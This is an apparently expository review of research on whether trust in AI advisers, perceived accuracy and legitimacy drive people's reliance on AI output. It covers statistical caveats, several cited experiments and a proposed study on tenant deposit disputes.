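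Researchers would learn more by measuring whether people check more when they have more reason to. They could change how often a chatbot is wrong, let people see its record, and vary how serious the consequences of a mistake are. If the tenant checked a filing deadline no more often than a paint colour, that would be better evidence of over-reliance than a low average rate of checking. With real conversations, researchers could have experts grade a sample of the answers and estimate the stakes, then compare how often users questioned wrong and right answers. They would still need to ask some users what they did after closing the chat.

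## Why reliance rises with trust and legitimacy, and when it does not

People who report more trust in an AI tend to follow its advice somewhat more often. If a survey of tenants found this about a chatbot that advises on deposits, there would be at least five possible explanations:

- Trust leads to action. A tenant feels confident in the chatbot, so she sends the letter it drafted.
- Perceived accuracy raises both trust and reliance. She thinks its answers are usually right, which makes her trust it and also gives her a reason to follow it.
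- Successful use builds trust. She sends the letter, gets her deposit back, and trusts the chatbot more afterwards.
- The questions overlap. The survey measures her trust partly by asking whether she would follow the chatbot's advice.
- Perceived legitimacy leads to acceptance. She considers the chatbot a proper source of legal advice, so she checks it less or feels that she ought to accept what it tells her.

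Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they have different practical implications. If trust itself drives reliance, a company could reduce over-reliance by making its chatbot seem less confident or friendly. If perceived accuracy drives both, this would work only if it also lowered users' estimates of how often the chatbot is right.

### How strong the link is

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict with a percentage certainty, and participants could open two pieces of evidence. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. At the end, they filled in a scale of trusting beliefs and intentions based on McKnight's work.

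Trust scores correlated at 0.425 with how often people used the AI's verdict, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variance in reliance (0.425² ≈ 0.18). With 208 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.31 to 0.53.

However, at least some of the published figures must be wrong. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation between trust and use of the AI's verdict in each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a clearly positive one only if the groups' average scores are far apart, and these groups barely differed. The three average −0.29, which is also the correlation the paper reports between trust and use of the evidence, so they may belong to that analysis.

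If 0.425 is right, it probably understates the link, because random error in either measure weakens a correlation. Psychologists call this attenuation and correct for it as follows:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of trust score × reliability of reliance score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If it is 0.90 for the trust scale and 0.60 for the reliance score, the correlation corrected for that error is 0.425/√0.54, or about 0.58, and trust would account for about 33% of the variance in reliance. The 0.60 is a guess, but a low value is plausible because each person's reliance score comes from only eight choices between two options. If the reliability of the reliance score were 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.50.

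The number of choices matters when comparing studies because it affects the observed correlation with trust even when the underlying link is equally strong. If eight choices have a reliability of 0.60, any two of them correlate at only about 0.16. Thirty choices of the same kind would have a reliability of about 0.85, which would raise the observed correlation from 0.425 to about 0.51.

The correction deals only with random error. If people raised their trust ratings to match what they had just done, the correction would magnify that distortion too.

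Other studies have found weaker links. Trust scores correlated with switching at 0.35 in the health advice study by Kopka and colleagues and at 0.25 in the student support experiment by Spillner and colleagues. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low".

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, but calculates them from averages rather than individual decisions. It groups decisions by how much the person trusted the AI at the time, from 0 to 10, and correlates each trust level with the switch fraction at that level. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

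In an invented example, the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a trust level of 0 to 70% at 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The average switching rates lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.32. The lower figure is the relevant one for predicting what a particular tenant will do.

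### Whether trust leads people to act

Most studies measure trust after people have made their decisions, so they can't show whether trust or reliance came first. Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust after each of 30 problems. Practising doctors made diagnoses, and the other participants answered school science questions. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI. The researchers then compared each rating with the participant's next decision.

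Both high and low trust predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures include only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

Trust came before the decision here but may not have caused it, because participants had just learned whether the AI was right. A doctor who has seen the AI miss two diagnoses in a row has reason both to rate her trust lower and to reject its next answer, even if the feeling of trust plays no part in that decision.

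In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason used the ratings to decide when to change what people saw.

| When the change applied | What people saw | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Trust of 4 or lower | Reasons for the AI's answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% |
| Trust above 8 | Reasons the AI might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Trust of 4 or lower | "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice | No clear improvement |
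| Trust above 8 | A 10-second wait before the final answer | Over-reliance fell |

Giving reasons for the AI's answer every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. A trust rating therefore seems useful for choosing when to intervene, at least if people are willing to give one after every answer. The researchers could not reliably identify moments of high and low trust from behaviour alone.

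These experiments don't show that trust causes reliance, because the researchers varied the information people received when trust was already high or low, not trust itself. An explanation shown early on can also affect how much someone trusts the AI later, so people with low trust in one group may differ from those with low trust in another, despite random assignment. With only 20 doctors and 30 lay people per group, a few unusual participants could have had a large effect on the results.

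A direct test would raise trust without changing how accurate the AI seems, then measure whether reliance rises. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came close with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city's plan to build flood barriers, then decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the project's risks. An AI assistant argued that the budget was too high, and participants decided again. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral, and whether it used examples from the participant's own work or hobbies.

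Neither warmth nor personal examples clearly changed trust, so the experiment could not test what happens when trust rises. Reliance also hardly differed between groups, with 38% to 44% of participants in each switching from approving the budget to rejecting it. Because every participant talked to an assistant that opposed the budget, the experiment cannot rule out that some would have switched anyway.

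After the second decision, participants rated their emotional trust in the assistant and their trust in its competence. Only trust in its competence predicted reliance (β = 0.209, p = 0.04). Participants whose trust in its competence was one standard deviation higher had a stronger tendency to reject the budget, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, after accounting for emotional trust, the first decision and several other differences.

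Emotional trust may still be related to reliance. The two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77, so few people had much of one and little of the other, which made their effects hard to separate. But the result suggests that reliance depends more on whether people think an AI performs well than on how they feel about it.

### Perceived accuracy as a shared cause

If people rely on an AI because they think it is competent, perceived accuracy could explain much of the link between trust and reliance. Suppose perceived accuracy correlated at 0.65 with both trust and reliance. This alone would produce a correlation of 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 between them, about the same as in the fact-checking study, even if neither trust nor reliance affected the other.

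There is good evidence that accuracy affects trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people trusted an adviser less if the adviser had made errors, and said they were less likely to use the adviser again. The errors accounted for about 12% of the variation in general trust and 15% of the variation in stated willingness to use the adviser again. The experiment did not measure whether people actually followed later advice.

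In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave a tool to 51 American gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber. The tool recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Each day for a week, drivers reported how much they trusted the tool, how their earnings compared with the estimate, and whether they wanted to use the tool less, the same amount or more the next day.

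Among drivers with the same trust in the tool, those who thought they had earned at least as much as it estimated were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it than those who thought they had earned less (p = 0.003). Once the analysis accounted for how drivers thought their earnings compared with the estimate, trust made no clear difference: an extra point on the five-point trust scale was associated with an increase of about three percentage points (p = 0.39).

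This is the clearest evidence that perceived accuracy can matter apart from trust, but it has limits. The study counted drivers who earned far more than the estimate as finding it accurate, so the result may partly reflect satisfaction with a good day. The trust score came from only three questions, and the analysis can't fully control for trust when the measure is imprecise. "Reliance" meant wanting to use the tool at least as much as before and completing the next day's survey, not driving at the recommended times.

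The study also compared four ways of presenting the estimates. The figures below come from statistical models and are for days when earnings fell short of the estimate.

| What drivers saw | Trust (1–5) | Chance of continuing to rely |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate for the week | 3.16 | 32% |
| An estimate for each day | 3.08 | 60% |
| Low, average and high estimates | 3.52 | 50% |
| Low, average and high estimates, with more cautious wording | 2.77 | 59% |

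Reliance was clearly higher with daily estimates and with cautious wording than with one weekly estimate. Trust was slightly lower in both cases, though these differences could be due to chance. Drivers may have found these versions more useful for planning, or more realistic, without having a higher opinion of the tool. A company that chose the most trusted version would have picked the plain range of estimates, which did not have the highest reliance.

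Reliance also depends on factors that have little to do with the AI's qualities. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists task difficulty and prior experience with the automation alongside trust and accuracy. A tenant may rely on a chatbot for court procedure but not for wording a polite letter, because she can write the letter herself.

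### Trust that results from use, and questions that overlap

Reliance can also affect trust. If the tenant follows a chatbot's advice and it works, she gains a reason to trust the chatbot that she would not have had if she had ignored the advice. Someone can also notice a mistake, reject the advice and then lose trust.

A small laboratory study shows how this can look like an effect of trust. In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), 18 people wore augmented-reality headsets and did practical tasks with instructions from a language model. The model gave three wrong instructions during the first task. Trust measured after the task correlated at 0.59 with the number of wrong instructions people had followed.

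Participants had rated their trust beforehand on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes it possible to test whether those with more trust followed more bad instructions.

| | Trust before | Trust after the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one wrong instruction (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 |
| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 |

The two groups had almost equal trust at the start. Most of the later gap arose because people who had followed none of the wrong instructions lost more trust, probably after noticing the mistakes. With so few people, the difference between the two declines could be due to chance. Even so, the correlation after the task is only weak evidence that trust caused the over-reliance.

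Participants' comments in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues suggest that low trust can lead people to check the evidence, and that the evidence can also lower their trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another trusted the AI less after seeing that its verdict contradicted the evidence. Since people rated their trust only at the end, both effects would have contributed to the negative correlation between trust and use of the evidence.

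The same study also illustrates how trust scales can overlap with reliance. The original paper treats the McKnight scale as a measure of trust, but Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes a revised version of the paper, describes the scale as "essentially measuring subjective reliance". Under this interpretation, the correlation of 0.425 is between how much people feel they rely on the AI and how much they actually do.

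The new label fits the intention items better than the belief items. Researchers could estimate the effect of the overlap by calculating the correlation separately for each set. If it were 0.50 for intentions and 0.25 for beliefs, for example, the combined figure would reflect how well people predict their own behaviour more than it would reflect trust.

### When trust and reliance come apart

The correlation between trust and reliance also depends on how much choice people have. If a housing charity requires its advisers to use a chatbot's drafts, they will all do so whether or not they trust the chatbot. Trust can't predict a behaviour that doesn't vary, so the correlation would be close to zero. Trust could still affect what the charity doesn't control, such as how carefully each adviser reads the drafts.

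Time pressure probably has a similar effect, because people may accept answers they would otherwise have checked. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) discuss time pressure as a danger in settings such as medicine, but none of the six studies they reviewed appears to have varied it, so its effect on the link between trust and reliance is still a guess.

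Fike and colleagues review a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that exposed people to an AI's errors, and report that reliance fell less than trust. In another study they review, describing a decision as risky affected people's stated trust more than their behaviour. But only Klingbeil's experiment introduced errors deliberately, and the declines in trust and reliance are hard to compare because researchers must first convert a one-point fall on a trust scale and a ten-percentage-point fall in agreement, for example, to a common unit.

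A person can sensibly keep relying on an AI after losing some trust in it. Suppose the tenant thinks she would answer 60% of legal questions correctly on her own and expects the chatbot to answer 90% correctly. It then makes a mistake, and she lowers her estimate to 75%. She trusts it less, but following it is still her best option. If her estimate fell below 60%, she would have reason to stop at once. Trust can therefore decline gradually while reliance first stays the same and then drops sharply.

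People may also rely on an AI more while rating it lower. In the flood barrier experiment, participants who were more familiar with AI terms trusted the assistant's competence slightly less but were more likely to follow its arguments. Yazan and colleagues suggest, without having tested either explanation, that these participants may have been overconfident in their own judgment of the arguments, or that they used the advice strategically without thinking highly of its source.

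These gaps arise partly because a trust score is a single number, while reliance varies from case to case. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broader impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case judgment. In the fact-checking study, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Each person gave the AI only one overall rating, so the ratings could not have predicted that difference.

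### Whether perceived legitimacy raises reliance

Perceived legitimacy could raise reliance by increasing trust, by making people check the output less, or by making them feel they ought to accept it. No study seems to have measured both perceived legitimacy and reliance on AI output in the same people, so all three explanations are partly inference.

| Proposed step | Closest evidence | What is missing |
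|---|---|---|
| A source that seems proper gains trust | Experiments on disclosing AI use | They measured trust in the person who used AI, not in the AI |
| A source that seems proper gets less checking | No direct evidence | People may check less because they expect it to be accurate |
| People feel they ought to accept its output | Levi and colleagues on obedience to governments | A chatbot that gives advice has no authority to be obeyed |
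| People who feel this follow the output | *More Isn't Always Better* measured reliance and felt pressure | Feeling pushed is different from feeling obliged |

In *More Isn't Always Better*, people made 50 predictions with AI advice and then said whether they had felt any pressure from the AI or found it pushy. This is similar to asking whether they felt obliged to follow the advice, but feeling pressured can be the opposite of feeling obliged. A tenant may comply with a tribunal without feeling pushed because they believe it has the right to decide, while a tenant who feels pushed by a chatbot may think it has overstepped its role.

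Even if legitimacy correlates positively with trust, and trust with reliance, legitimacy may not correlate positively with reliance. Suppose legitimacy correlated at 0.50 with trust, and trust at 0.425 with reliance. If legitimacy affected reliance only through trust, the correlation between legitimacy and reliance would be 0.50 × 0.425, or about 0.21. Without that assumption, it could be anything from −0.57 to nearly 1. It might be negative, for instance, if people who find a tribunal's AI legitimate also feel freer to question it because they trust the appeal process.

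Some definitions of trust and legitimacy also overlap. Fike and colleagues interpret an AI system's integrity, one of Mayer and colleagues' three properties, partly as its perceived legitimacy or institutional backing. Under that definition, a correlation between legitimacy and trust can't show that one causes the other.

The flood barrier experiment gives some reason to doubt that a source's standing strongly affects reliance. The experts had officially assessed the project, while the chatbot had no stated authority. Yet between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot. However, participants heard from the chatbot last and could ask it questions, which they could not do with the experts. The researchers also did not ask participants which source they considered legitimate, and the city was fictional, so a wrong decision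 would have harmed nobody.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* instead examines what people are willing to let an AI do. Its 121 participants completed a questionnaire measuring their values and read advice on eight everyday dilemmas from three AI advisers, all of which took those values into account. The first adviser reached the decision that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second reached the same decision for other reasons. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite decision.

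In 40% of choices about whom to ask for advice, participants chose the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision. They chose the adviser that matched on both in 31% and the one that matched only on the decision in 29%. They may have wanted another view from someone who understood their concerns, rather than agreement. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" decision.

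Participants then considered new tasks, such as responding to a conflict or screening job candidates. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when choosing whom to consult, and 38% of the time when choosing whom to let act for them. The tasks were the same, so the kind of task cannot explain the increase. People may have felt that an AI should not apologise to a friend on their behalf, which would be a judgment about legitimacy. They may also have feared a mistake they could not correct in time. The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether they trusted it or followed its advice, so it cannot separate these explanations.

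### An experiment that measures all three

To find out how trust, perceived legitimacy and reliance are related, researchers would have to vary accuracy and legitimacy separately and measure all three responses in the same people. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used part of this design. Two groups received identical advice and were told it was 80% accurate, but one group was told it came from a person and the other that it came from an AI. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from the label.

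Researchers could adapt this to deposit disputes. Participants would first see an AI's answers to ten practice cases and learn which were right, then decide 20 further cases without feedback. Chance would determine three things separately, giving eight versions:

- For accuracy, the AI gets either six or nine of the practice cases right.
- For authority, either the housing tribunal or a private company runs the AI.
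- For process, the operator either consulted tenants' and landlords' groups before introducing the AI or consulted nobody.

All participants would receive the same advice on the 20 main cases, so differences in reliance would come from what they believed about the AI rather than from the advice. Some of the advice would be wrong, and half would favour the tenant. Participants would answer alone before seeing the advice, so the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR. A button would open the relevant law, so the researchers could measure whether participants checked the advice. Another group would answer twice without advice, to show how often people change their answers anyway.

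After the practice cases, participants would estimate how many of the next 20 answers would be right, and rate their trust in the AI and its perceived legitimacy. The trust questions would leave out intentions. The legitimacy questions would ask whether the AI was a proper source for such answers and whether people ought to give them weight. Half of the participants would answer these questions only at the end, to show whether answering them first affected behaviour or making decisions first affected the ratings.

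| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Trust leads to action | Authority or process raises trust and reliance, while estimates of accuracy stay the same |
| Perceived accuracy raises both | A better practice record raises both, and trust predicts little once the analysis accounts for estimated accuracy |
| Successful use builds trust | People who followed more advice report more trust at the end, even if early trust did not predict whether they followed it |
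| The questions overlap | Adding questions about intentions strengthens the link with reliance |
| Legitimacy leads to acceptance | Authority or process raises legitimacy and reliance, and people open the law less often, while trust and estimated accuracy stay the same |

The most likely complication is that people will expect a tribunal's AI to be more accurate than a company's, even when their practice records are identical. Their accuracy estimates would show this, but comparing the two authorities could then no longer isolate the effect of legitimacy. Consultation is less likely to affect expected accuracy, so the experiment should vary the process as well as the authority.

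Even if an experiment clearly showed that consultation raised both legitimacy and reliance, people might be following the advice for some reason other than legitimacy. Consultation might have made the operator seem kinder, for example. The disclosure experiments leave the same kind of doubt. Researchers could reduce it by repeating the experiment with a different change, such as adding an independent body to handle complaints, and checking whether legitimacy and reliance again rise together.

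The study would also have to be large. If the share of advice that people follow has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a five-point effect of authority with 80% power would take about 800 people. Testing whether authority matters more when the AI has a poor record would take about 3,100 people, assuming the effect is five points larger in that case. Few experiments on trust and reliance have been close to that size.
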